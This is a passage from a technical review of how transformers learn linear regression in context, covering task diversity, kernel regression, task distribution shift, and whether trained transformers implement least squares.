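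For isotropic inputs, D reaches d² and the bound is d²/K up to the logarithm, consistent with the exact formula. When the variances are unequal, D can be far smaller. One of the paper's simulations uses 200 examples per prompt and 100 dimensions, with variances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With 100,000 tasks and the step size from the paper's theoretical examples, D is only about 50 in this setting, although the layer has 10,000 weights. In the simulations, raising the dimension from 10 to 100 hardly changed the error when the variances were unequal in this way.

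Because every prompt has its own task, the bound cannot separate the number of tasks needed from the number of prompts needed. The exact theory shows that, for isotropic inputs, the number of prompts must be of order d², but the number of tasks only has to be of order d.

Wu and colleagues also compare the fully pretrained layer with optimally tuned ridge regression. If the noise is at least comparable to the signal and test prompts are about as long as pretraining prompts, the layer's excess risk is within a constant factor of ridge regression's. With variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and test prompts a hundred times shorter than pretraining prompts, the layer's excess risk is about ten times that of ridge regression.

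Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, allow almost any model and any type of task. In place of Gaussian data, they assume a bounded loss and a stable model, which means that replacing one of m examples in a prompt changes the expected loss by at most a constant divided by m. With one prompt per task, the excess risk on the known tasks is then at most of order

√(number of weights/(N·K)),

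apart from logarithms and a factor that grows with the stability constant. Having more prompts for each task reduces this error further. For new tasks there is an additional error of order √(number of weights/K), and more prompts per task do not reduce it.

These bounds are too loose to predict how many tasks a real transformer needs. For a model with 9.5 million weights, the size Garg and colleagues used, the bound for new tasks falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about 9.5 million tasks. The proof that transformers are stable gives a constant that grows exponentially with depth. With a moderate limit on the attention weights (Γ = 1 in the paper's notation), this constant exceeds a billion for 12 layers.

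Li and colleagues trained transformers of this size on noiseless tasks in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions, with unlimited prompts for each task. Errors on new tasks were nearly equal across dimensions when N/d and K/d² were the same, so the number of tasks needed grew as d². Models with up to 64 times as many weights had almost the same errors.

Li and colleagues found this surprising, because on the order of d tasks are enough to estimate the task covariance, which is all that a suitable form of ridge regression needs. A lack of prompts cannot explain the result. More likely, the transformers partly memorised the known tasks, which a linear layer cannot do. In a separate test with 20 known tasks in 5 dimensions, errors were higher on new tasks that were further from the nearest known one. The d² growth also differs from the roughly linear growth of the threshold in the experiments of Raventós and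 colleagues, and no theory yet accounts for both.

### The same behaviour without attention

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) showed that kernel regression, a much simpler method, both generalises to new tasks and later memorises the old ones. Kernel regression compares a new input with every training input, using a similarity formula fixed in advance, and predicts a weighted sum of these similarities. It has no attention and does no feature learning, meaning it cannot build new internal representations from the data.

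Each training input is a whole prompt, written as one long vector. In the main experiment, a prompt has 7 examples and a query in 5 dimensions, which makes 47 numbers, and all prompts share 16 tasks. The theory covers kernels that depend only on the lengths of two prompt vectors and their inner product. As the number of prompts grows, learning goes through three phases:

- The model predicts with the average of the known tasks.
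- It learns to use the examples in the prompt. Its error on new tasks falls and approaches that of ridge regression.
- It memorises the known tasks. Its error on new tasks rises again, to that of the finite-task predictor.

The error on the known tasks falls throughout and never shows the rise on new tasks.

The kernel experiment used up to 50,000 prompts, which was too few to reach memorisation. The calculated curves extend to 10¹² prompts. To observe this last phase, Turnbull and Simon used a network with a fixed random first layer, which approximates kernel regression but can train on billions of prompts. With 8 tasks in 4 dimensions, the network's error on new tasks was lowest after roughly a million prompts and rose after about ten million.

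This happens because these kernels learn low-degree polynomials of the prompt before high-degree ones. The average task times the query has degree one. The next useful term, Σᵢ yᵢ · xᵢᵀx_query, has degree three because it multiplies an output, an input and the query. A linear attention layer computes the same term, up to a constant, after isotropic pretraining. The finite-task predictor also has terms of degree five, seven and higher, which pull the estimate towards individual known tasks.

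In the example with known tasks +1 and −1, with prompts of ten examples and σ² = 1, the best predictor of degree three multiplies the query by (Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ/10)/1.3. For a new task of 0.5, this gives a coefficient of about 0.38, not far from ridge regression's 0.45, while the full finite-task predictor gives 1.00. The degree-three and finite-task predictors both come from minimising the same pretraining loss on these two tasks. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the model generalises because it underfits the finite-task predictor.

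According to the paper, most accounts of why models generalise first and memorise later involve separate circuits competing inside a transformer, but kernel regression goes through the same phases without such circuits. Explanations of in-context regression therefore cannot treat attention as essential, although transformers may still have competing circuits.

Linear attention still learns from far fewer prompts than the kernel. The kernel needs about N²d²/2 prompts to learn the part of degree three. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples, that is 320,000 prompts, while the linear attention layer needs a few thousand. The kernel's input vector also has a fixed length, so the kernel cannot handle prompts of varying length as a transformer can. Most of the experiments used a kernel designed for this problem, whose predictions are always linear in the query.

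In this theory, task diversity depends on the statistics of the known tasks as well as their number. The degree-three part depends on their mean and covariance, while the memorising terms depend on higher-order statistics such as skewness and excess kurtosis, which are zero for a Gaussian distribution. A large random sample of Gaussian tasks comes close to the Gaussian values of all these statistics, but a small set can be chosen to have the right mean and covariance. A random-feature network trained on four tasks chosen this way, in three dimensions and with 96 examples per prompt, predicted new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after nearly a billion prompts.

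Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. They trained every model on 256 tasks in 8 dimensions, with mean zero and identity covariance. With an ordinary random set of tasks, the model first approached ridge regression and then began to memorise. Memorisation began later with a symmetric set whose kurtosis was 30 per cent of its original value. With the excess kurtosis removed, the model kept generalising until training ended at about 19 million prompts. The number of tasks was the same each time, so it cannot by itself determine when a transformer memorises.

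It is unclear whether a transformer trained on more tasks than the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues would eventually memorise them. Kernel regression would, given enough prompts, because its predictions converge to the finite-task predictor for any K. If transformers behave the same way, the threshold only reflects how far training has gone. But when Raventós and colleagues trained their small model for four times as long, the threshold did not change, and above it the model's predictions kept getting closer to those of ridge regression. Limited capacity could explain this, since a small transformer may be unable to store thousands of tasks however long it trains.

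## Which new tasks pretraining prepares a model for

A single linear attention layer pretrained on unlimited tasks from N(0, I) can estimate any task vector w from the prompt. It multiplies c, a noisy estimate of w computed from the prompt, by a matrix learned in pretraining. With isotropic inputs and long prompts, this matrix is close to the identity, so the layer recovers w almost exactly. If the outputs have no noise, the relative error for a task vector a hundred times longer than any in pretraining is the same as for the pretraining tasks.

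Pretraining on a restricted set of tasks gives no such guarantee. The layer drops any component of a new task that no pretraining task had, as it did when there were fewer tasks than dimensions. But if the whole pretraining distribution lacks a direction, even unlimited further tasks drawn from it do not help. Performance on new tasks therefore depends on the number of pretraining tasks, which directions they cover and how much they vary along each.

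### A measure of task misalignment

Letey and colleagues calculate the test error of the linear layer when pretraining tasks come from N(0, C_train) and test tasks from N(0, C_test), for any two covariance matrices. As in the earlier theory of linear attention, the inputs have variance 1/d in each direction and all dimensions and sample sizes are large. The result is

test error = scalar term + ⟨C_test, 𝒦⟩, with ⟨C_test, 𝒦⟩ = tr(C_test 𝒦)/d.

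The scalar term covers the noise in the outputs and the sampling noise in the test prompt. It depends on C_test only through its trace, so the directions of the test tasks don't affect it. The other term measures misalignment, and 𝒦 depends only on pretraining.

A simpler measure is tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d. For C_train = diag(1.6, 0.4), it equals 1 if the test tasks have the same covariance and 2.125 if the two variances are swapped. It is the task version of tr(Σ_T Σ_S⁻¹), the trace that determined the error of least squares when the inputs shift. But it assumes that the layer has learned C_train perfectly, and it becomes infinite when one of the training variances is zero. Apart from errors caused by having too few prompts, the worst the layer can do with a component it has not learned is to drop it, so the actual error stays finite.

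𝒦 takes these limits into account. Let R again be the covariance matrix of the K pretraining tasks, and let q = (tr(C_train)/d + σ²)·d/N be the variance of the noise in c. With more than d² pretraining prompts,

𝒦 = e·F(q) − q²·F′(q).

Here F(q) is the matrix that (R + qI)⁻¹ approaches in high dimensions, F′ is its derivative with respect to q, and e is the error on the known tasks divided by B/d². With fewer prompts, q is larger and the formula has one more term.

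The formula becomes much simpler with unlimited tasks and prompts. Along a direction where the pretraining tasks have variance s, the layer then recovers the fraction s/(s + q) of a task's component. The corresponding eigenvalue of 𝒦 is the square of the fraction lost, (q/(s + q))², which is at most 1. The table applies this to pretraining tasks with variance 1.6 in half of the directions and 0.4 in the other half, for noiseless prompts with N = M = 2d.

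| Test variances in the two halves | tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d | Misalignment term | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.625 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 and 1.6 | 2.125 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 2 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The scalar term is 0.19 in every row. A longer test prompt reduces it but leaves the misalignment term unchanged, because q depends on the length of the pretraining prompts.

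Letey and colleagues prove that, for a given C_train and a given trace of C_test, the error is lowest when all test tasks lie along the direction in which the pretraining tasks vary most. Test tasks that match the pretraining distribution are therefore not the easiest ones. If only the orientation of C_test can change, the error is lowest when its strongest directions line up with those of C_train, and highest when the order is reversed. The proof applies when there are more than d² prompts, and numerical checks suggest that the same holds for fewer. After isotropic pretraining, all test covariances with the same trace give the same error.

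In simulations with 120 dimensions, 240 examples per prompt and about 58,000 prompts, the linear layer's error agreed with the theory. Letey and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention on 1,600 prompts in 20 dimensions and tested it on many task distributions. The misalignment term ranked these distributions almost exactly as the transformer's error did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The simple trace was nearly as good for ranking, at 0.96. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity between representations, reached only 0.39. All the test covariances shared their eigenvectors with C_train, so the experiment did not test the transformer on rotated tasks.

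### When more tasks or matching tasks do worse

More pretraining tasks can raise the error on poorly aligned test tasks. Suppose the pretraining tasks have variance 2 in half of the directions and zero in the rest, and the test tasks lie entirely in the zero-variance directions. With very few pretraining tasks, the layer predicts almost zero on any new task, so its error is about 1, the variance of the outputs. With unlimited tasks and N = M = 2d, the error rises to 1.16, because the layer now uses the prompt in all the directions that pretraining covered, where c contains only sampling noise for these test tasks. In the simulations of Letey and colleagues, the error on poorly aligned tasks also sometimes rose steadily with K.

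The best pretraining distribution can also differ from the test distribution. In the next table, the test tasks always have variances 1.6 and 0.4. The columns give the test error after pretraining on three distributions with the same total variance. Prompts are noiseless and unlimited in number, with N = M = 2d.

| Tasks per dimension, K/d | Pretraining variances 1 and 1 | 1.6 and 0.4 (matching) | 2 and 0 |
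|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| unlimited | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

When there are few pretraining tasks, it is better to concentrate them on the directions that matter most and neglect the rest. With unlimited tasks and prompts, a pretraining distribution that matches the test distribution is always best, provided that N = M, because pretraining then minimises the test error itself. Letey and colleagues found the same pattern for variances that fall as a power law. When K was small, a somewhat steeper spectrum in pretraining lowered the error, but a much steeper one raised it. The advantage of the somewhat steeper spectrum shrank as K grew.

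Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe a trade-off in using heavy-tailed pretraining distributions, which produce extreme tasks more often than a Gaussian does. Heavy tails help a model identify the right task under distribution shift, but they also make it generalise worse, especially when data are scarce.

### Tasks confined to a subspace

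Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, describe task shift as an angle. Their pretraining tasks lie in an r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional task space, apart from a tiny variance ε in every direction. The test tasks lie in another r-dimensional subspace, tilted away from the first by an angle θ in each of its dimensions. The inputs are isotropic with variance 1. As the prompts get longer and ε goes to zero, the test error approaches

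r·sin²θ + σ².

The layer's stored matrix becomes the projection onto the pretraining subspace, so the layer keeps the part of the task vector inside that subspace and drops the part outside. If the task vector is tilted out of the subspace by an angle θ, a fraction sin²θ of its squared length lies outside. The squared length averages r, so the average error without noise is r sin²θ. For r = 5, this is 1.25 at 30 degrees, 3.75 at 60 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the error is the same as always predicting zero.

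The order of the limits matters. With any fixed ε above zero, the layer would recover every direction if the pretraining prompts were long enough. But Kwon and colleagues used ε = 0.00001 in their experiments, and with r = 5 the layer would need pretraining prompts of about 500,000 examples to recover even half of a component outside the subspace.

Pretraining on several subspaces removes the dependence on the angle for all tasks in the space they span. Suppose half of the pretraining tasks come from one r-dimensional subspace and half from another orthogonal to it. No pretraining task combines components from both, but the layer learns the projection onto the 2r-dimensional space that the two subspaces span, so it also recovers the combinations. Kwon and colleagues prove that for noiseless prompts the error is below δ if N exceeds (2r + 1)(r/δ − 1) and the test prompts are at least as long.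 For r = 5 and an error of 0.05, or 1 per cent of the output variance, this threshold is 1,089 examples. For four subspaces, which would fill a 20-dimensional task space, it is 2,079.

In the linear layer, this result comes from the directions that the additional subspace adds and does not depend on the tasks coming in separate groups. The best weights depend only on the average covariance of the tasks, so a single Gaussian spread over all 2r dimensions, with the same total variance, would give the same weights.

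A full transformer could in principle treat the two groups separately, so its behaviour is harder to predict. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model in 20 dimensions with r = 5. After pretraining on two subspaces, its error on long prompts was close to zero at every angle. After pretraining on one subspace, its error approached r·sin²θ, as in the linear layer. The prompts had 150 noiseless examples, enough for least squares to recover any task exactly, so this error came from the pretraining and not from a lack of information in the prompt.

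### How many tasks a subspace needs

Kwon and colleagues assume unlimited tasks. In *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2025) study how the subspace dimension r interacts with the number of tasks K. They also use a linear layer, and measure its error on known tasks, new tasks from the same subspace, and new tasks from N(0, I). One step of their derivation is not rigorous, but simulations agree with the results.

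For very long pretraining prompts without noise, the behaviour changes sharply at r = K. The table uses K = d/2 tasks, 4d² prompts and test prompts of 4d examples.

| Subspace dimension r | Known tasks | New tasks in the subspace | Unrestricted new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1d | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.25d | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.5d | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.75d | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| d | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

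When the subspace's dimension r is below the number of known tasks K, the known tasks span the whole subspace, so new tasks from it are as easy as known ones. A smaller subspace lowers the error on both because the layer can discard sampling noise in more directions, but the layer also discards more of an unrestricted task. When r is above K, the layer learns only the K directions that the known tasks happen to span, and changing r does not affect the error on known or unrestricted tasks. Letey and colleagues show that, for any C_train, the transition occurs where K equals the rank of C_train, whatever the test distribution.

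When trained on fewer prompts, the layer can do worse on unrestricted tasks than predicting zero. For r = 0.1d and 1.5d² prompts instead of 4d², its error on these tasks is 1.15. Takanami and colleagues trace this to a noise term that grows with the part of the prompt's task estimate outside the pretraining subspace. After training on a limited number of prompts, the weights for directions outside the subspace are not exactly zero, so the part of the estimate in those directions adds random errors to the prediction.

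Takanami and colleagues recommend pretraining near r = K as a compromise between specialised and general performance. This advice applies if K is fixed. If K and r could both be raised to d in the example, all three errors would be 0.25, which is slightly worse on known tasks and much better on unrestricted ones.

They also report that perfect pretraining data can be harmful. In one experiment they replaced the noisy estimate c in every pretraining prompt with the exact task vector, as if the prompts were infinitely long, and the error on new tasks in the subspace stayed high. With exact task vectors, training never changes the weights for directions outside the subspace, so they keep their random starting values. At test time, sampling noise from the prompt enters the prediction through these weights. When the pretraining prompts are finite, their sampling noise pushes the same weights towards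 zero, much as a ridge penalty would.

The sharp transition may be specific to long prompts and linear attention. Takanami and colleagues saw no sharp change in a layer with softmax attention, although its errors on known and new tasks also fell as r became smaller. Its error on unrestricted tasks stayed higher than the error from always predicting zero. They suggest that longer pretraining prompts would make the predicted effects more visible.

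### Tasks with several outputs

The condition on the pretraining tasks becomes more subtle when each output is a vector. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, study prompts in which every output y solves Ay = x, where the task is an invertible d × d matrix A. The correct answer is therefore y = A⁻¹x. Their linear layer predicts

ŷ = P · ((1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ) · Q · x_query,

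with two trainable matrices P and Q. For long prompts and isotropic inputs, this approaches P·A⁻¹·Q·x_query. The prediction is correct for every task if P and Q are both the identity matrix. However, other choices may also fit all the pretraining tasks.

Suppose every pretraining matrix is diagonal. Then the weights P = diag(1, 2) and Q = diag(1, 0.5) give zero pretraining error, because their effects on a diagonal matrix cancel. But if a new task has an A⁻¹ with 2s on the diagonal and 1s off the diagonal, the layer replaces the two 1s with 0.5 and 2. Even pretraining on infinitely many diagonal tasks would not rule out these weights.

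Cole and colleagues call a pretraining distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if all weights that are optimal for the pretraining distribution, in the limit of long prompts, are also optimal for the test distribution. If this condition holds, the test error goes to zero as the number of pretraining prompts and the lengths of the pretraining and test prompts grow, and the part of the error bound that comes from the difference between the distributions shrinks as 1/M. The condition is necessary for a guarantee because, without it, training could find weights that are optimal for the pretraining tasks but not for the test tasks, although it might still happen to find weights that work on both.

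Two simpler conditions are each enough for diversity:

- Every test task lies in the support of the pretraining distribution.
- Multiples of the identity are the only matrices that commute with A₁A₂⁻¹ for every pair of pretraining tasks A₁ and A₂. In this case pretraining is diverse relative to any test distribution.

Three matrices drawn at random almost surely meet the second condition in any dimension, so three tasks can be diverse in this sense even though infinitely many diagonal tasks are not. With long prompts, pretraining a single-output layer takes at least d tasks, but each matrix task has d outputs for every input. Cole and colleagues pretrained on symmetric matrices with random eigenvectors and eigenvalues between 1 and 2. When they changed the eigenvalue range at test time, the error curves almost coincided with the original one as the test prompts grew longer.

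Cole and colleagues contrast this with regression on a single output, where they say diversity depends only on the number of samples. That holds if the tasks vary in every direction, as in the analysis of Zhang and colleagues, but not for the low-dimensional tasks of Kwon and Takanami, where even with unlimited samples the model does not learn the directions missing from the tasks.

### Tasks from part of a sphere

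In the linear theory with long prompts, pretraining prepares a model for new tasks if the pretraining tasks span the task space. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that full transformers need more. They used task vectors of length 1, which form a sphere, and drew the pretraining tasks from a cap around one pole. The cap's half-angle φ ranged from 15 degrees to 180 degrees, which covers the whole sphere. Even the narrowest cap contains vectors that span the whole task space.

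The transformers had ten layers and were trained on about 7.4 million prompts, each with 50 examples in 10 dimensions. Goddard and colleagues tested each transformer on 5-degree-wide bands of tasks at increasing distances from the pole. For φ below about 120 degrees, a transformer predicted well inside its pretraining cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, its error was low and nearly the same across the whole sphere, including outside the cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135 degrees.

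In 10 dimensions, a cap of 120 degrees contains 94 per cent of the sphere, and one of 135 degrees contains 99 per cent. The transition does not seem to depend on this share, however, because it stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the cap contains only 75 per cent of the sphere. Reducing the number of layers from ten to three or two did not move the transition either.

The remaining tasks are few, but some of them are far from anything in pretraining. A task 175 degrees from the pole is 55 degrees from the edge of a 120-degree cap. The predictor with the lowest possible pretraining loss rules out all tasks outside the cap, so Goddard and colleagues take the nearest task inside the cap as its best possible estimate. For this task, that estimate would have a squared error of 0.85, compared with 1 for predicting zero. The transformers did far better because, like those of Raventós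 and colleagues, they had not learned the predictor that is optimal for their pretraining tasks. Some of this ability appeared well before the transition, starting with caps of about 45 degrees, which contain less than 1 per cent of the sphere.

When the prompt had few examples, transformers pretrained on caps of up to about 90 degrees had lower errors inside the cap than least squares, because they could rule out most tasks in advance. The transformer pretrained on the narrowest cap did worse than least squares on long prompts.

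Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining tasks from 4 to 2,048, training 480 models in all. Models trained on few tasks predicted poorly even on new tasks inside the cap, and models needed more tasks when the cap was wide. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap predicted well only inside that cap. To predict well on the whole sphere, models needed both a wide cap and many tasks.

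These results limit Kwon and colleagues' suggestion that in-context learning appears to generalise to unfamiliar tasks because those tasks lie in the span of the pretraining tasks. Their GPT-2 model fits this explanation, since it handled every mixture of two subspaces. But the tasks in a 90-degree cap also span the whole space, and transformers pretrained on them did not predict equally well on tasks from the other half of the sphere.

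One difference between the experiments is symmetry. The tasks in a subspace average to zero, because a subspace that contains w also contains −w. A cap of less than 90 degrees contains no such pair, so its tasks have a nonzero average, which a model can store and use as a default. The theory of Letey and colleagues cannot represent this difference, because it assumes tasks with mean zero and describes them only by their covariance, which is the same for w and −w. In the sphere experiments, −w was often the hardest task for a model that had learned w.

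## Whether trained transformers carry out least squares

Least squares is equally accurate on the tasks w and −w, because reversing the sign of every output in the prompt reverses the sign of its prediction. A transformer with a much larger error on −w therefore cannot be running least squares on those prompts. Yet many papers describe transformers as learning to run least squares, gradient descent or another standard algorithm on the examples in the prompt. Whether they do matters under distribution shift, because least squares keeps working on prompts unlike those in pretraining.

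### Why matching predictions are weak evidence

Part of the evidence that transformers learn an algorithm is that their predictions are similar to those of textbook methods. Garg and colleagues found that transformers' errors were close to those of least squares. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues then compared trained transformers with several estimators in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022). According to *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (2026), the trained models can resemble least squares, ridge regression or Bayesian estimators, depending on the model and the data.

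The rest of the evidence comes from weights built by hand. Akyürek and colleagues constructed weights that make a transformer take a gradient step or update a ridge solution to include one new example, and Bai and colleagues later constructed transformers that approximate ridge regression to any desired precision. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained weights of a single linear attention layer matched constructed ones. A full transformer has softmax attention, layer normalisation and feed-forward layers, so that match does not carry over directly.

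A transformer can match an algorithm's predictions on prompts like those in pretraining without carrying out that algorithm. Other algorithms may give the same predictions on those prompts and differ only on shifted ones. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates and the second is zero in every pretraining prompt. Least squares then gives the same predictions on these prompts whether it uses both coordinates, only the first, or their sum. Now take a test prompt with task vector (1, 2) and noiseless examples at (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose outputs are 3 and −1. For the query (2, 1), the three procedures predict 4, 2 and 4.5 respectively, and the correct output is 4.

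### Pretraining on half of the input space

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, ran such a test in 20 dimensions. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers on prompts with 40 noiseless examples, drawing a new task vector from N(0, I) for each prompt. For the main experiment, they projected every pretraining input onto the same random 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the transformer on inputs from that subspace, its orthogonal complement and the whole space.

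Inside the subspace, the transformer did about as well as least squares when the prompt had too few examples to determine the task. With more examples, the error of least squares fell several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. The transformer's error was far higher on inputs from the complement, and it rose gradually as the inputs included more of the complement. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

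Hill and colleagues also tested whether the transformer was running least squares on only the part of each input that lies in the pretraining subspace. They projected the test inputs onto the subspace, kept the original outputs and ran least squares on the result. The transformer's errors did not match those of this method either. Restricting the task vectors instead of the inputs gave nearly the same results, and for task vectors the failure also appeared with 5-dimensional and 15-dimensional subspaces. Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how transformers generalise in context.

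### What the failure rules out

The experiments rule out distribution-free least squares, which would give the least squares answer for any prompt, but the transformers could still have learned another algorithm. For example, the single linear layer studied by Kwon and colleagues takes one gradient step and projects the result onto the subspace of pretraining tasks. This is an algorithm, even though it fails outside that subspace.

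Pretraining favours whatever predicts best on the pretraining distribution. If all task vectors lie in a known 10-dimensional subspace and the outputs have almost no noise, the best predictor runs least squares within that subspace. For a task orthogonal to the subspace, the outputs act as pure noise in this regression, and fitting them adds error. The table compares this predictor with ordinary least squares (the minimum-norm solution for short prompts) in 20 dimensions. It lists expected squared errors for tasks with an average squared length of 10, so predicting zero has an error of 10.

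| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary least squares, any task | Least squares in the subspace, familiar task | Least squares in the subspace, orthogonal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 0 | 35 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 13.4 |

Perfect pretraining would therefore produce large errors on orthogonal tasks. The same predictor needs only 10 examples for a familiar task, while ordinary least squares needs 20. When Hill and colleagues restricted the task vectors to 5, 10 or 15 dimensions, their transformers' error on familiar tasks also levelled off after about that many examples.

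Two of their other results are also consistent with the transformer being a predictor adapted to its pretraining distribution. A transformer trained on noisy outputs and tested on clean ones had errors close to those of ridge regression, the best predictor for noisy Gaussian tasks. Hill and colleagues also fitted a coefficient vector to the predictions of a task-restricted transformer. The part of this vector inside the pretraining subspace was on average about nine times as long as the part outside. This is evidence against least squares only if the prompts' tasks extended outside the subspace, because on familiar tasks least squares would also stay inside it.

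The experiment with restricted inputs needs a different explanation, because its task vectors cover all directions and pretraining does not constrain predictions for inputs outside the subspace. Ordinary and projected least squares both reach the lowest possible pretraining loss, but the transformer matched neither outside the subspace. A likely reason is that the weights for unused directions kept their random starting values, as positional encodings may do for positions beyond the pretraining length.

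Stored answers cannot explain the results of Hill and colleagues, because every prompt had a new task vector and the restricted transformer still predicted well inside its subspace. This counts against *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which takes the results as consistent with memorisation in place of an algorithm. The paper is more convincing when it treats the experiment as a counterexample to the claim that good in-context regression is evidence of a general procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* takes a middle position that fits the evidence better, namely that in-context learning is algorithmic but the training distribution shapes the algorithm.

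### The gap on familiar prompts

Hill and colleagues regard the gap inside the subspace as even more fundamental than the failure outside it, but least squares is a very strict standard when the data are noiseless. Once the examples determine the task, least squares makes only rounding errors, and its squared error can be as small as about 10⁻¹⁴ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The squared error of Garg's transformer after 40 examples was far larger, at 0.012 before division by the dimension. If the outputs had noise of variance 1, least squares would have an excess risk of 1.05, and an additional error of 0.012 would increase it by only about 1%.

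Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, call these two standards statistical and numerical least squares. They tested transformers by the numerical standard, on noiseless prompts with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. At first, each added layer reduced the error more than an added step of gradient descent does. But 64 layers were hardly better than 32, and the squared error stalled at about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times that of gradient descent run to convergence.

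They then made the true coefficients ten times larger, which raised the squared error of a 12-layer transformer by a factor of 10⁸. Least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero are all linear in the outputs, so their error would rise by a factor of about 100. The best predictor for this pretraining distribution is also linear in the outputs, so adaptation to that distribution cannot explain the failure. The likely cause is that prompts with such large coefficients are too rare in pretraining to affect the loss much, as were the shifted inputs on which Ahuja and Lopez-Paz saw failures.

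Liu and colleagues trace the limited precision to multiplication, which every gradient step requires. They prove that a single softmax attention head cannot exactly square its inputs for all possible values. In their experiments, two layers could copy numbers or apply a linear map with a squared error of 10⁻⁸, but eight layers trained to multiply numbers reached only 10⁻⁶. Linear attention and other polynomial models can multiply exactly. When they trained such models to reproduce single gradient steps and applied them repeatedly, the squared error fell to about 10⁻¹³. But they had specified the algorithm in advance, and they have not obtained the same precision by training on regression prompts alone.

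The GPT-2 architecture also normalises the vector at each position before the final readout, so no prediction can exceed a fixed size, while a least squares prediction grows without limit as the query grows. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) observed a similar effect in a transformer trained on nonlinear functions, whose predictions settled at finite values as the query moved far away. A GPT-2 model therefore cannot carry out least squares on every prompt, and the remaining question is how wide a range of prompts it handles.

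### What the spectral signature measures

Hill and colleagues also examined the transformer's internal representations. At each position of the prompt, the model keeps a vector of 256 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. For each prompt, they collected the vectors at all the input positions, just before the final readout, and computed the directions in which these vectors vary most.

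For familiar prompts, two directions accounted for most of the variation, and they were nearly the same in every prompt. Hill and colleagues call this stable pair a spectral signature. For prompts from the complement, the variation was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

They turned the signature into a test by scoring how well each prompt's two leading directions matched a reference pair. They fitted a Gaussian to the scores of familiar prompts and marked the region that should contain 95 per cent of them. The table shows how many new prompts fell inside this region.

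| Pretraining inputs | Prompts from the subspace | Prompts from its complement |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace only | 94% | 19% |
| Whole space | 91% | 93% |

The 19 per cent is the informative number, because the 94 per cent follows almost directly from how the region was built. The second row shows that the signature depends on the transformer's pretraining data, since the model trained on the whole space treats both kinds of prompt alike.

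Hill and colleagues also report that a stronger signature correlates with lower error. They calculated this correlation on familiar and orthogonal prompts pooled together, so any measure that separates the two groups would correlate with the error. A correlation within each group would be better evidence that the signature predicts errors on individual prompts.

The signature is weak evidence of which algorithm the transformer uses. The final vectors only have to encode one number, so they could vary in few directions whatever algorithm produced them. A transformer that ran exact least squares inside the subspace might have the same signature. The two directions are also only part of the representation. Discarding all the others changed the restricted model's predictions by a mean squared difference of 0.195, which is 2 per cent of the output variance but 16 times the squared error of Garg's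 transformer after 40 examples.

### Closed-form solutions in small models

Small models allow a more direct search for the algorithm. Hagiwara's first experiments had found the constructed least squares mechanism in only a few trained transformers. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), Hagiwara improves the construction by masking the query, so that it no longer enters the averages over the examples. The transformers have two layers and only four numbers per position, and they fit a line with an intercept to 50 noisy examples. The exact solution is

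ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where u is the query, x̄ and ȳ are the means of the examples, V is the variance of their inputs and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs.

The best of ten trained models had a test error of 0.000058. Hagiwara regressed that model's output on nine candidate terms and a constant. The coefficients of ȳ, (C/V)u and (C/V)x̄ were 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and all the others were below 0.02 in absolute value. The divisor in the second layer's normalisation also followed V closely, as the construction requires. The correlation between their reciprocals was 0.97.

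Only one other run had a correlation above 0.9. Its test error was 0.000109, slightly higher than the 0.000095 of a run with a correlation of 0.35. As in the first experiments, a model could be accurate without this mechanism.

Even for the best run, the regression shows only that the outputs match the formula on prompts like those used in training. Four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size give almost the same test error, 0.000061. Hagiwara argues that two layers are probably too few for so many steps, which would favour the closed form in small models. Training on the least squares predictions themselves, with a penalty that pushed unnecessary output weights towards zero, may also have favoured it. The experiment shows that training can produce the closed form under these conditions, but larger models trained on ordinary outputs may learn a different method.

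### Recovering a transformer's prior

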